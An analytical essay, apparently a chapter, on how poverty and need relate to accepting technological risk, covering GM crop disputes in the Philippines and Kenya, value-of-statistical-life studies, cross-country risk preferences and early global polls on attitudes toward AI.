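Paarlberg (2008), an American political scientist, argued in *Starved for Science* that such caution reached Africa mostly from Europe. Europeans lost little by rejecting GM food, because few of them farm, their farms are already productive and their food is cheap. They accepted GM medicines, which offered them clear benefits. In Paarlberg's account, their caution about GM food spread to Africa because European donors and United Nations programmes helped governments there draft strict biosafety laws, African exporters feared losing European customers, and groups such as Greenpeace lobbied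 officials and the press.

Critics reply that African governments had their own reasons for refusing GM crops. Zambia sold farm produce to Europe and had few laboratories that could check a GM crop. Zerbe (2004), in *Feeding the famine?*, argued that American food aid also served to open markets for American biotechnology, which gave African governments a reason to distrust the aid. Others feared that farmers would come to depend on foreign companies for patented seed.

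Paarlberg and these critics disagree less about the facts than they seem to. A government that rejects GM maize to protect its sales in Europe is both following European tastes and serving its own interest. The main question is whether African governments would have welcomed GM crops if Europeans had been willing to eat them.

The evidence for Paarlberg's theory of European influence is mixed. South Africa grows GM maize although it trades heavily with Europe. Burkina Faso adopted Bt cotton in 2008 and began to abandon it in 2015 because the fibres were shorter and sold for less, a commercial reason unrelated to European fears. Africans were also less favourable than Asians toward GM crops in the Environics poll of 2000, before the dispute over food aid, though European campaigners may have reached them by then. The theory seems to explain why African countries adopted strict laws better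 than it explains why Africans still go to court to enforce them.

Many of those laws follow the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty that governments adopted in January 2000 and that took effect in September 2003. Its central procedure, called advance informed agreement, requires the exporter to notify the importing government before the first shipment of a living GM organism for release into the environment, such as seed for planting. That government has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to decide, based on a risk assessment, whether to allow the import, refuse it or set conditions. A failure to reply does not count as consent. The procedure does not depend on an agreed list of products, unlike the Rotterdam Convention's consent procedure for pesticides.

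The rules are lighter for grain meant for food, animal feed or processing. A country that approves a GM crop for domestic use must post the decision in a shared database within 15 days, and other countries can then apply their own import laws.

The protocol's precautionary clause covers both seed and grain. It allows, but does not require, a government to restrict a GM organism to avoid possible harm, even when scientists know too little to settle how much harm it might do. Governments may also weigh some social and economic effects, and an exporter with new evidence can ask a government to review its decision. The United States and Argentina, both major exporters of GM crops, have not joined the treaty.

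### Golden Rice and the cost of delay

Golden Rice contains added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. In 2004 the FAO estimated that more than 200 million people lacked enough vitamin A. The patent owners let farmers in developing countries grow the rice without paying fees if their sales are below $10,000, which makes it harder to object that the rice gives companies control over seed. Critics called the rice an expensive, high-tech answer to the deficiency.

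The Philippines went furthest toward growing Golden Rice. In July 2021 the government gave PhilRice, the state rice institute, a permit to plant it commercially. In October 2022 Masipag, a network of farmers and scientists, and Greenpeace Southeast Asia asked the Supreme Court to stop the planting, the Inquirer reported. The Supreme Court passed the case to the Court of Appeals, which revoked the permit on 17 April 2024, citing the constitutional right to health and the protection of the environment. The appeals court also ordered the University of the Philippines Los Baños to stop work on a Bt aubergine, according to Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*. After the appeals court modified its order that August, PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to overturn it.

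The Philippines still accepted some GM crops. Its farmers have grown Bt maize since regulators approved it in 2002. ISAAA reports that in surveys of four provinces, Bt maize raised productivity by an average of 30%, though its seed costs about twice as much as ordinary hybrid seed. In April 2026 regulators approved another GM rice, with extra iron and zinc, for commercial planting. Companies and their allies are also trying to influence the courts. ISAAA and an industry group, CropLife Philippines, held a workshop on biotechnology for judges in autumn 2026, a year after a similar event with the seed company Bayer.

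Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life years over a decade because Golden Rice was delayed. Arguments about slowing AI have since taken up the same idea, that people lose a technology's benefits while it is held back for safety reasons.

An estimate of this kind multiplies the yearly harm from a deficiency by the share that the new crop would prevent, and then by the years of delay. Stein, Sachdev and Qaim (2006) estimated that vitamin A deficiency cost India 2.3 million years of healthy life each year. They thought that Golden Rice might prevent 9% of that loss if few people ate it and it worked poorly, or 59% if it was popular and worked well, which is roughly 0.2 to 1.4 million healthy years for each year of use. Wesseler and Zilberman's total comes to 140,000 a year, or about 6% of the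 yearly loss, which is below even the low estimate.

They also put a dollar figure on the opposition. A GM crop is hard to withdraw once farmers have planted it, so a cautious government may wait even when the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. Wesseler and Zilberman's model accounts for this value of waiting. It implies that, to justify not having approved the rice, India's government must have believed that approval carried costs of at least $199 million a year. This figure is inferred from the delay rather than measured, and it assumes that the government weighed costs and benefits as the model does.

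The weakest assumption is that the rice was ready in the early 2000s. The first version contained little beta-carotene. A much richer one followed in 2005, but breeders still had to move the trait into local varieties without losing yield, and one of their leading candidates yielded poorly in field trials. Stone and Glover (2017), in *Disembedding grain*, blamed these breeding problems more than activists for the delay. The developers didn't seek regulators' approval until after that decade, so India's government was not withholding a finished product. If usable seed had existed for two of the ten years, the same method would give 280,000 lost life years instead of 1.4 million. If none existed, opponents could be responsible only for slowing the research. They did slow it somewhat, for example when a crowd broke through a fence and destroyed a trial field in the Philippines.

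The estimate also assumes that people would buy yellow rice and that India had no quicker way to reduce the deficiency, such as vitamin capsules. It is easier to blame opponents for the delay in the Philippines after April 2024, because seed and a permit both existed and a court stopped the planting at the opponents' request. But the loss there depends on how many Filipinos at risk would have eaten the rice, and nobody had the chance to find out.

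### Kenya's ban and who wanted it

Kenya passed a law for approving GM crops in 2009, but in November 2012 its cabinet banned GM imports and open cultivation until experts had reviewed the health risks. The experts reported in 2014, but the government never published their findings. In October 2022, during a drought, President William Ruto's cabinet lifted the ban, and at least four lawsuits followed. *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (2025), a court ruling published by Kenya Law, describes most of this history.

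| Date | Step in the Kenyan dispute |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | The High Court suspends the lifting of the ban, citing the precautionary principle |
| October 2023 | The environment court rejects a challenge by the Law Society of Kenya |
| November 2024 | The High Court strikes out the other cases as already decided |
| March 2025 | The Court of Appeal blocks GM imports until it has heard an appeal |
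| June 2026 | American officials report that Kenya still enforces the ban on GM imports |

In March 2025 the appeal judges reasoned that a mistake with GM crops would be very hard to undo, because the crops breed with other varieties and spread through seed markets. The government had not disputed this. The judges did not find that GM food is dangerous, and they expected the delay to last only "a couple of months". Fifteen months later the ban on imports was still in force, according to Gitonga (2026), in *FAIRS Country Report Annual*. The concern about undoing a mistake applies mainly to grain that farmers could plant, so milling the imports first, as Kenya's southern neighbours had insisted in 2002, would have addressed much of it.

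The ban became more expensive in the middle of 2026, when a dry spell ruined much of the crop in western Kenya. In *Dry Weather Decimates Kenyan Harvest*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, Gitonga and Kimitei (2026) halved their forecast for the maize harvest to 2.2 million tonnes and estimated that Kenya would need to import a record 2.3 million. They expected Tanzania, Uganda and Zambia, which grow non-GM maize, to export about 1.6 million tonnes in total to all buyers. South Africa had another 2.5 million to sell, but the ban severely limits what Kenya can buy there. Maize from Argentina, Brazil and the United States also faces a 50% tariff, so lifting the ban would not open every market.

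Sihlobo (2026), in *Drought-hit Kenya should lift ban on GMO maize imports*, urged Kenya to do so for the sake of food security. Sihlobo is South Africa's presidential envoy on agriculture and also works for the country's farm lobby, which would gain from maize sales to Kenya. Zambia may gain if the ban stays, because it had a record harvest in 2026 and its maize can enter Kenya duty-free.

Growing GM maize at home would not have saved Kenya's 2026 harvest, because Bt maize resists insects, not drought. Milling MEA's *Kenyan scientists defend voluntary adoption of Bt maize* cites court submissions that Kenya loses more than 400,000 tonnes of maize a year to stem borers. That is a serious loss, but only about a sixth of the imports that Kenya needed in 2026. In *Maize tangled in policy debates on price, GMOs*, Leny (2026) reports opponents' argument that poor soils and a lack of fertiliser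 reduce yields more than pests do. The biosafety regulator approved Bt maize in 2025, but a court in Kisumu put its sale on hold. The court has since heard final arguments and was due to receive written submissions by July before giving judgment, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Court hears final arguments in GMO maize case*.

European influence is visible in Kenya, but it does not explain the whole dispute. Greenpeace Africa celebrated the 2025 ruling at a joint press conference with the Kenya Peasants League and a Kenyan biosafety group. But Kenya exports almost no maize (about 5,000 tonnes from a harvest of 3.4 million in 2025–26), so fear of losing European sales can hardly explain the ban. The campaigners' main concerns are public consultation and control over seed. In November 2025 another Kenyan court struck down rules against saving and sharing uncertified seed, a decision Leny describes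 as part of the same movement.

Kenyan farmers disagree about GM crops. The Kenya Peasants League sued to keep them out of the country, while a farmer complained in AgWeb's *Delayed Planting of Genetically Modified Crops in Kenya is Costly* that activists' lawsuits were keeping approved maize and potato seed from people who wanted to plant it. Mbugua reports in *Bales of hope* that farmers in coastal Lamu already grow Bt cotton, the only GM crop on sale in Kenya, and value its resistance to bollworms.

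Other countries were similarly divided. Indian farmers planted Bt cotton before their government allowed it, yet most Indians Pew later surveyed said GM food was unsafe. In the Philippines, a state institute developed Golden Rice for the poor, and a network that includes poor farmers helped to stop it. An official negotiating for Kenya or India therefore presents the position that prevailed at home, which the people with the most urgent needs may have opposed.

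## Research on income and the risks people accept, from the 1970s to 2021

Since the 1970s, researchers have measured how much danger people accept by studying what they give up for safety and how they gamble. This evidence is more direct than bans and lawsuits, which are a poor guide to what people in urgent need would accept. Poorer people generally pay less for safety, partly because they have less money. But missing information, lack of cash and distrust can also make people pay less, and surveys on the environment often found more worry in poorer countries than in richer ones.

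### The value of a statistical life

Suppose a worker would pay at most $900 to cut the chance of dying on the job this year by 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 such workers each paid $900, they would spend $9 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this $9 million the workers' value of a statistical life, which is the payment divided by the cut in risk (900 ÷ 0.0001). It is not a price at which anyone would agree to die or a measure of how much a person's life matters.

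Economists usually estimate the payment from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than similar safe ones, so a worker who takes the safe job gives up some pay for safety.

The value people place on a cut in risk rises with income, mainly because an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. The income elasticity is the percentage by which this value rises when income rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 1, rich and poor people give up the same share of their income for the same cut in risk. If it is above 1, poorer people give up a smaller share, and economists would call safety a luxury.

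Viscusi and Aldy (2002), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, reviewed more than 60 studies from ten countries and estimated that the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life is about 0.5 to 0.6. American regulators use similar elasticities. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, objected that such elasticities look nonsensical when applied to much poorer populations. The estimates in Viscusi and Masterman's *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2017) show why. They start from a value of $9.6 million per statistical life in the United States and apply different elasticities to an income of $621 a year, the average for low-income countries in 2015.

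| Elasticity | Value of a statistical life | Payment for a cut of 1 in 10,000 | Share of a year's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | $931,000 | $93 | 15% |
| 1.0 | $107,000 | $11 | 1.7% |
| 1.1 | $67,000 | $6.70 | 1.1% |
| 2.0 | $1,000 | $0.10 | 0.02% |

An elasticity of 0.52 implies that someone living on less than $2 a day would give up nearly eight weeks' income for a gain in safety that an American would give up six days' income for. This is hard to believe, because someone that poor may struggle to buy food.

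Viscusi and Masterman used 953 estimates from 68 wage studies to calculate the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life, which was about 0.5 within the United States and 1.1 in other countries. The plausible range for the second figure is 0.96 to 1.25. Because this includes values below 1, it does not establish that safety is a luxury, meaning a good on which people spend a larger share of their income as they get richer. In *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Masterman and Viscusi (2018) used surveys that asked people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, and found an elasticity of about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones.

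There is very little evidence from the poorest countries. Of the 13 countries outside the United States in the wage data, 11 were high-income and two, India and Pakistan, were middle-income. Researchers outside the United States tend to anchor on American results. Their published values averaged $15.6 million, compared with $13.0 million in American studies, even though incomes in their countries were lower. The elasticity could be well above 1 at very low incomes, since it reached 2.6 among the smallest published values. But this evidence is indirect, and a direct test found no evidence that the elasticity changes with income.

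### What travellers and households gave up for safety

Wage studies assume that workers know the dangers of different jobs and can choose between them, which is doubtful in many poor countries. In *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life*, León and Miguel (2016) studied a setting where the dangers were well known, the estuary that passengers had to cross between Sierra Leone's international airport and its capital, Freetown.

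The ferry cost about $2, took 100 minutes including a bus ride, and had a death rate of 4.4 per 100,000 passenger trips. The water taxi cost about $40, took 35 minutes, and had a death rate of 2.6. A hovercraft that ran from time to time had a death rate of 3.9. The helicopter cost $70 to $80, took 12 minutes, and had a death rate of 18.4.

Each choice gives evidence of how a traveller weighs money, time and danger. The water taxi costs $38 more than the ferry but saves 65 minutes, which is worth about $11 to someone who values their time at $10 an hour. That traveller would pay a net $27 to reduce the risk of death by 1.9 in 100,000. If they find the two options equally attractive, their value of a statistical life is about $1.4 million.

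León and Miguel interviewed 561 travellers in 2012 about 1,793 trips. They estimated the average value of a statistical life at $577,000 for Africans and $924,000 for everyone else, though the margins of error overlapped. The African travellers earned about $62,000 a year on average, adjusted for local prices, so the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary Sierra Leoneans.

Income explained surprisingly little of the variation among travellers. The income elasticity was only about 0.03. León and Miguel's *Transportation Choices and the Value of Statistical Life* (2013), an earlier draft, had reported 1.77 alongside the same two averages. An estimate that changed this much between drafts is weak support for any theory about income. Travellers who felt they had little control over their lives took somewhat greater risks, but this fatalism and income together explained only part of the gap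 between Africans and others.

Many passengers also seem to have misjudged the danger. Six in ten ranked the ferry as the safest crossing, and 84% of those who took it gave safety as a reason, although the water taxi had a better safety record. León and Miguel's calculation counts ferry passengers as accepting extra danger to save $38, even if they believed the ferry was safest. The results were broadly similar when León and Miguel left out first trips, but experienced travellers could hold the same mistaken belief.

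Much poorer people in western Kenya faced a comparable choice. In *Spring Cleaning*, Kremer, Leino and colleagues studied a charity's project to encase springs in concrete, which keeps dirt and animal waste out of the water. The charity could not afford to protect every spring at once, so the researchers chose at random which of 184 springs to protect first. Protection cut contamination at the spring by two-thirds and diarrhoea among young children by about a quarter. The water was free, but many families could reach another source on a shorter walk, so the extra minutes they walked to a protected spring show how much they valued cleaner water.

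On average, families valued a year's access to a protected spring at about 32 working days of walking. The researchers valued a day of a water collector's time at $0.088, or 7% of the local farm wage, which made a year of cleaner water worth $2.96. By their calculation, families gave up time worth at most $769 for each child's death averted.

That dollar figure depends heavily on the value of time. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty policies, gives $2,715 using a higher value of time. Valuing time at the full farm wage would raise the figure to about $10,600. Even that figure is far below the $231,000 that Viscusi and Masterman's method gives for Kenya, though their method concerns adults' own safety.

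### Why poor people may pay little for protection

Low income does not fully explain the Kenyan result, since families with more possessions were no more willing to walk for clean water than neighbours with fewer. J-PAL suggests that families either did not understand how dirty water causes diarrhoea or placed a lower value on children's health than planners assume.

Kremer and colleagues found little sign that families lacked basic knowledge. Families who knew more about preventing diarrhoea did not value protected springs more, and neither did families who had an extra year's experience with one. But a family can know that dirty water causes illness without knowing how many deaths a protected spring prevents, and child deaths are too rare for neighbours to notice the spring's effect on them.

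People have responded strongly to more specific warnings. Madajewicz and colleagues (2007), in *Can information alone change behavior?*, studied Bangladeshi households whose wells contained arsenic. Learning that their well was unsafe made households 37 percentage points more likely to switch wells within a year, and those that switched spent far longer fetching water.

Lack of cash cannot explain why a Kenyan family would not walk further, since walking is free. It may explain the low dollar figure, because the researchers estimated the value of time partly from the cash families said they would pay. A shortage of cash also matters for protection that people have to buy. *Micro-Loans, Insecticide-Treated Bednets, and Malaria* (Tarozzi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2014) found that 52% of households in Orissa, in eastern India, bought insecticide-treated mosquito nets at a fairly high price when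 they could pay with a small loan. The trial did not offer the nets for cash, so it does not show how much the loans increased purchases.

Others refuse protection because they distrust whoever is offering it, so their refusal isn't evidence that they care less about their health. Between the 1920s and the 1950s, French colonial doctors in central Africa forced millions of villagers to take injections against sleeping sickness, some of which had terrible side effects. *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) found that areas that had more of these campaigns now have lower vaccination rates, and that people there more often refuse a free blood test.

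The Kenyan families probably gave up so little both because they were poor and because the benefit was hard to see. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how much danger they would knowingly accept.

### The risk-income paradox

Researchers also measure risk acceptance by offering people a choice between a gamble and a sure sum of money. Within countries, most studies find that richer people choose the gamble more often, though some find no link. This suggests that poverty makes people cautious, but some comparisons between countries find that people in poorer countries take more risk.

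*All over the map* (L'Haridon and Vieider, 2019) reports experiments with 2,939 students in 30 countries, using real money adjusted for local prices. Students in poorer countries were more willing to gamble. *Growth, Entrepreneurship, and Risk-Tolerance* (Bouchouicha and Vieider, 2019) used surveys of about 107,000 people in 78 countries. The surveys asked people how closely they resembled someone who values adventure and taking risks. Within a country, richer people were more tolerant of risk, but people in richer countries were on average less tolerant of it than people in poorer countries. Bouchouicha and Vieider called this the "risk-income paradox".

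The two patterns can coexist. Suppose that on a scale of willingness to take risks, the richer half of each country scores one point higher than the poorer half, and each half of a poor country scores two points higher than the same half of a rich country. The poor country then has the higher average, although its poorer half is more cautious than its richer half. A theory that a low income only makes people bolder, or only makes them more careful, cannot explain both patterns.

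Economists have proposed explanations that do not rely on present need. Parents in a dangerous country may raise their children to cope with risk. Or bold people may have had more children than cautious people while a country was poor, and fewer once it was rich. Bouchouicha and Vieider found support for the second explanation in data on family size.

The pattern between countries is less certain than the one within them. For *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), Falk, Becker and colleagues surveyed about 80,000 people in 76 countries, asking them to rate their own willingness to take risks and to choose between imaginary lotteries and sure payments. L'Haridon and Vieider cite an analysis of those data that found a much weaker link between risk-taking and national income than the student experiments had. They suspect that self-ratings capture more than a taste for gambles. The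 same objection applies to the question about adventure, although answers to it did predict real gambles in a district of India.

The differences between students were also modest. L'Haridon and Vieider's fitted equation implies that a 50% chance of winning €20 was worth about €10.70 to students in a country as poor as Ethiopia and €9.40 to Americans. But students in poorer countries also minded losses more, so their greater willingness to take risks disappears when a gamble includes a possible loss. For an even chance of winning €20, the equation implies that Americans would risk losing about €11.30 and students in a country as poor as Ethiopia about €10.70. This second calculation relies on a single question that combined gains and losses, but such gambles are closer to the choice people face with a dangerous technology.

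### A line that people cannot afford to fall below

In *The Moral Economy of the Peasant* (1976), the political scientist James Scott argued that farmers in South-East Asia who lived close to hunger put safety first, preferring a crop that reliably fed the family to one with a higher average yield that might fail. Yet very poor people sometimes take desperate chances. *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?* (De Courson and Nettle, 2021) offered a model that can account for both kinds of behaviour. The model assumes a level of resources below which life becomes extremely hard.

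Suppose a household needs $100 to get through the month and can either keep what it has or take a gamble with an even chance of gaining or losing $30.

| Money in hand | Chance of having at least $100 without the gamble | Chance with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | 0% | 50% |
| $110 | 100% | 50% |
| $200 | 100% | 100% |

The household with $80 should gamble even if its chance of winning is only 20%, because it will certainly fall short if it doesn't. The household with $110 should not gamble, but the household with $200 can take any such bet that pays on average, because losing would not push it below the line.

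De Courson and Nettle built their model to explain crime. In the model, stealing is the gamble, and severe punishment does little to deter people below the line because their situation is already bad. The same logic fits the hungry Zambian villagers who looted the GM maize that their president had called poison. If they believed him, they chose a possible danger over certain hunger.

The model explains differences between countries less convincingly. L'Haridon and Vieider report that villagers in rural Ethiopia, who presumably lived closer to the line, had much the same attitudes to gambles as Ethiopian students. The stakes were also too small to lift anyone out of poverty for long. The model predicts bold choices only when a gamble could meet an urgent need, so it gives no reason to expect poor people to welcome a risky technology whose benefits may arrive in ten years or go to someone else.

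### Wealth and worry about technology

Sociologists and political scientists had meanwhile developed theories about what people worry about, as distinct from the risks they accept. In *The Silent Revolution* (1977), the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people give priority to whatever was scarce when they were growing up. People who grew up with hunger or war want order and economic growth, while those who grew up secure take these for granted and care more about free expression, a say in decisions and the quality of their surroundings, which Inglehart called post-materialist priorities. The theory implies that concern about pollution and other side effects of technology should grow as secure generations replace insecure ones.

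The German sociologist Ulrich Beck reached a similar prediction through different reasoning in *Risk Society*, published in German in 1986. Beck argued that people in industrial countries had quarrelled mainly over how to share wealth until most of them had enough, and then quarrelled more over dangers that industry created, such as radiation and toxic chemicals. Many of these dangers are invisible and people depend on scientists to detect them, so they are easily overlooked where hunger is visible. But Beck also expected the worst hazards to be concentrated in poor countries, so his theory does not imply that poor people have less to fear.

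A simple version of these theories predicts that people in poorer countries will worry less about the environment. Gallup's Health of the Planet survey tested this in 24 countries in 1992. Dunlap and Mertig (1995) reported in *Global Concern for the Environment* that greater national wealth went with less concern more often than with more. Inglehart replied the same year in *Public Support for Environmental Protection* that people may support protection either because they hold post-materialist values, as many Scandinavians do, or because the pollution around them is severe. This revision is reasonable, but the theory no longer predicts that worry rises steadily with wealth.

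*Predictors of public climate change awareness and risk perception around the world* (Lee, Markowitz and colleagues, 2015) used polls from 2007 and 2008 in 119 countries. In much of the rich world, more than 90% of people had heard of climate change, while in many poorer countries only a minority had. But among people who had heard of it, those in poorer countries generally saw it as a greater threat to themselves and their families. A population can therefore seem unconcerned because few people know about a risk, even if those who do are worried.

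In *Environmental attitudes in international comparison*, Franzen (2003) found that people in richer countries were more willing to accept higher prices and taxes to protect the environment. Together with the research on the value of a statistical life, this suggests that income affects spending on safety more reliably than it affects worry.

### What need makes people do and what is fair to ask of them

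In 1991 Lawrence Summers, then the World Bank's chief economist, signed a memo arguing that polluting industries should move to the poorest countries, partly because people there earn the least, so their illness and deaths would mean the least lost income. Summers later described the passage as ironic.

*Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) describes the value of a statistical life as people's willingness to exchange their own income for reductions in the risks they face. This value is a sensible guide when a government spends its own citizens' money. If Burundi applied the American value, it could require each person to pay $960 for a 1 in 10,000 reduction in risk. That sum was nearly four years' income there in 2015 and could have bought far more health in other ways.

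A foreign company that creates a danger can pay to reduce it, and the poverty of people living nearby does not make the precautions more expensive. Their low willingness to pay is therefore a poor reason to set a lower safety standard.

The case is harder when people in a poor country would accept a danger in return for jobs or money. Forbidding the exchange could leave them worse off, just as banning a dangerous pesticide can harm a farmer who has no affordable substitute. Their agreement matters if they understand the danger, can refuse without going hungry and receive the benefit themselves. It does not bind their neighbours, who may face the same danger without agreeing to it.

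## The first worldwide surveys on AI, 2019 to 2022

The first worldwide surveys on AI produced conflicting results on whether people in poorer countries worried more about it, as they often had about the environment. In 2019, hopes for AI had little to do with national income. In 2021, people in the poorest countries seemed the most wary, but in January 2022 the World Economic Forum announced that people in "emerging economies" were more optimistic. All these surveys took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

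### The 2019 World Risk Poll

Between May 2019 and January 2020, Gallup interviewed 154,195 people in 142 countries for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. It asked them whether each of three technologies would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years: GM foods, nuclear power, and "machines or robots that can think and make decisions, often known as artificial intelligence".

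Gallup used probability samples everywhere, but Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019) reports that interviewers visited homes in nearly all of Africa and telephoned people in North America and most of western Europe. In the typical country of central and western Africa, 80% of those selected took part, compared with 6% in North America. The African results are therefore at least as trustworthy as those from North America.

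Worldwide, 41% of people expected AI to mostly help and 30% expected it to mostly harm. *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020) gives averages for each region. People were most likely to expect harm in Latin America and the Caribbean (49%), North America (47%) and Europe (43%), and least likely in East Asia (11%). In Africa, 31% expected harm and 41% expected help, so Africans were more hopeful than Europeans or North Americans.

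Income did not explain this pattern well. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019), people in low-income and high-income countries were about equally likely to expect AI to help, although they disagreed about the other two technologies.

| Technology | "Mostly help", low-income countries | "Mostly help", high-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| GM foods | 42% | 22% |
| Nuclear power | 52% | 39% |
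| AI | 45% | 44% |

This comparison is useful because the same people answered the same question about all three technologies. If people in poor countries simply welcomed new technology, or tended to give interviewers positive answers, they should have favoured AI too. They were keener on the two technologies that promise food and electricity, which many of them lacked. Support for GM foods was also higher in countries where more people struggled to afford food and shelter. This fits a narrow version of the theory of need, in which people accept a technology's risks when it would meet a need they already feel. Few people in 2019 can have thought AI would meet such a need.

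Neudert and colleagues found that attitudes also varied by occupation. Business executives and government officials were the most hopeful group (47% "mostly help"), while construction and manufacturing workers more often expected harm (42%) than help (35%). Farmers and fishers, who make up much of the workforce in poor countries, were the least likely to expect harm (28%), but 17% said they did not know.

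### The reversal of 2021

Gallup repeated the question in 2021. Covid-19 cut the number of countries from 142 to 121, and interviewers telephoned people where they could, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation (2024). Worldwide, 39% expected AI to help, 28% expected it to cause harm, 22% had no opinion and 8% did not know. The overall result had barely changed, despite large shifts in opposite directions.

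| Region | Mostly harm, 2019 | Mostly harm, 2021 | Mostly help, 2019 | Mostly help, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and Caribbean | 49% | 34% | 26% | 30% |
| North America | 47% | 34% | 41% | 33% |
| Europe (three sub-regions in 2021) | 43% | 27–35% | 38% | 38–48% |
| South Asia | 33% | 36% | 31% | 31% |
| Africa (four sub-regions in 2021) | 31% | 33–51% | 41% | 22–30% |
| East Asia | 11% | 13% | 59% | 57% |

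In low-income countries, 35% of people answered "mostly harm", as did 34% in lower-middle-income countries. Lloyd's Register Foundation published no matching figures for the two richer groups, but we can make a rough estimate. About half the world's people live in the two poorer groups. If 34% of them expected harm and the world average was 28%, the average for the richer half must have been about 22%. China accounts for more than a third of that half, and only 13% of people there expected harm. Without China, the average for upper-middle- and high-income countries rises to between 27% and 29%.

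Outside China, the gap between richer and poorer countries was therefore modest, at perhaps six or seven percentage points. Americans were as likely to expect harm (34%) as people in lower-middle-income countries.

In Lloyd's Register Foundation's poll, eastern Africa was the only region of Africa or southern Asia where a majority expected AI to cause harm (51%, against 22% who expected it to help). In the other regions, between 33% and 37% expected harm, although the foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* reported "clear majorities" across Africa and southern Asia. Within eastern Africa, expectations of harm were highest in Tanzania (62%), Kenya (57%) and Uganda (57%), and the first two are lower-middle-income countries rather than low-income ones. Some of the apparent effect of poverty was therefore specific to eastern Africa.

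Nine of the ten countries with the most hopeful net scores were high-income, led by South Korea (+55), Japan (+49) and Finland (+48). China was the only exception. The foundation suggests that people are more hopeful where companies develop AI, because those economies gain the most from it. The United States doesn't fit this explanation well, since it led the world in AI but its people were evenly split.

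The foundation also cites exposure to digital technology as an explanation, because people without internet access were more likely to expect harm (32%, against 26% of those with access). If internet access were all that mattered, about 31% of people in low-income countries and about 27% in high-income countries would have expected harm. Access could therefore explain a good part of the modest gap between income groups. But on the same assumption, only about 30% of people in eastern Africa would have expected harm, far below the actual 51%.

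Religion may explain another part of the difference. Among people who called religion important in their daily lives, 34% expected harm from AI, compared with 21% of others. This gap partly reflects differences between countries, since people in China tend to be hopeful about AI and not very religious. But it also appeared within the United States, where 25% of more religious people and 43% of the rest expected AI to help.

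In its summary of the poll, Lloyd's Register Foundation also suggests that people in some poorer countries see AI as a way of reinforcing existing discrimination. The evidence for this is thin. Worldwide, 35% of people who had experienced discrimination expected harm from AI, compared with 32% of those who had not.

None of these explanations accounts for the change since 2019, because Africans did not suddenly lose internet access or become more religious. Changes in the poll itself may explain much of it. Gallup surveyed 11 countries in eastern Africa in 2019 but only seven in 2021, and the missing ones included Ethiopia, the region's most populous country. The switch to telephone interviews also left out people without phones, but their absence is a less likely cause. They tend to be poorer and less connected, so leaving them out should have made the results more hopeful.

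The wording also changed, and the 2021 question described machines that decide "on their own". It followed a question about riding in a car without a human driver, which 65% of people said would feel unsafe. In 2019 the AI question had followed questions about GM foods and nuclear power. Most people in Europe and the Americas expected GM foods to do harm, while eastern Africans tended to favour them, and some of that feeling may have carried over to their answers about AI. This would explain why fear later fell in the West and rose in Africa, but it is a guess, and East Asians also disliked GM foods yet had high hopes for AI in both years.

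The share of North Americans who took neither side also rose from 12% to about 33%. So large a rise in two years looks more like an effect of how interviewers asked the question than a change in opinion. The claim that people in the poorest countries are the most afraid therefore rests on a single wave of the poll, and the previous wave found Africans more hopeful than Westerners.

### The announcement that emerging economies were more optimistic

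Between 19 November and 3 December 2021, Ipsos surveyed 19,504 adults under 75 in 28 countries through its online panels. The World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022) reported a "clear divide" between high-income and emerging economies. In China, 78% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, as did 76% in Saudi Arabia and 70% in Peru. Agreement was 35% in the United States, 32% in Canada and 31% in France.

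Ipsos' *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries' level of economic development* found a similar divide over trust. In China 76% of people, and in India 68%, trusted companies that use AI as much as they trusted other companies, compared with about a third in Britain, Canada and France.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 20 publics in late 2019 and early 2020, in the same survey that asked whether GM foods are safe. In the typical public, 53% of respondents considered AI good for society. *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* reported majorities with that view in most of the Asian publics, including India and rich ones such as South Korea. This suggests a difference between Asia and the West more than one between poor and rich countries. Neither these results nor those on GM foods show what people in the poorest countries think.

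### How both findings can be true

The two headline findings of 2021 mostly concern different countries. The "emerging" countries that Ipsos found optimistic included China, Peru and Saudi Arabia, though the World Bank classes Saudi Arabia as high-income. None of the 28 countries Ipsos surveyed was low-income, and they did not include Tanzania, Kenya or Uganda. The two polls had similar results for two large countries they both covered. China was among the most hopeful in each, and the United States was lukewarm at best.

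Poll results differ most for Latin America. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, 30% of people there expected AI to mostly help and 34% expected it to mostly harm. Ipsos asked about 13 areas of life, from education to the cost of living. In each of the six Latin American countries it surveyed, an average of at least 70% across those areas expected AI to make things better for them and their families.

Part of this difference must come from the people Ipsos could reach. Its panels missed people who were offline and over-represented the better-off, who were more favourable to AI than others in the same country. In the Ipsos survey, 57% of more affluent respondents trusted companies that use AI, compared with 50% of all respondents. *General attitudes toward AI*, a review by the AI policy research group GovAI, reports the same tendency in earlier polls in rich countries. The pattern resembles the risk-income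 paradox, in that richer people were more favourable within countries but people in richer countries were less so. A panel that over-represents the affluent will also make a country look too hopeful about AI, most of all where few people are online.

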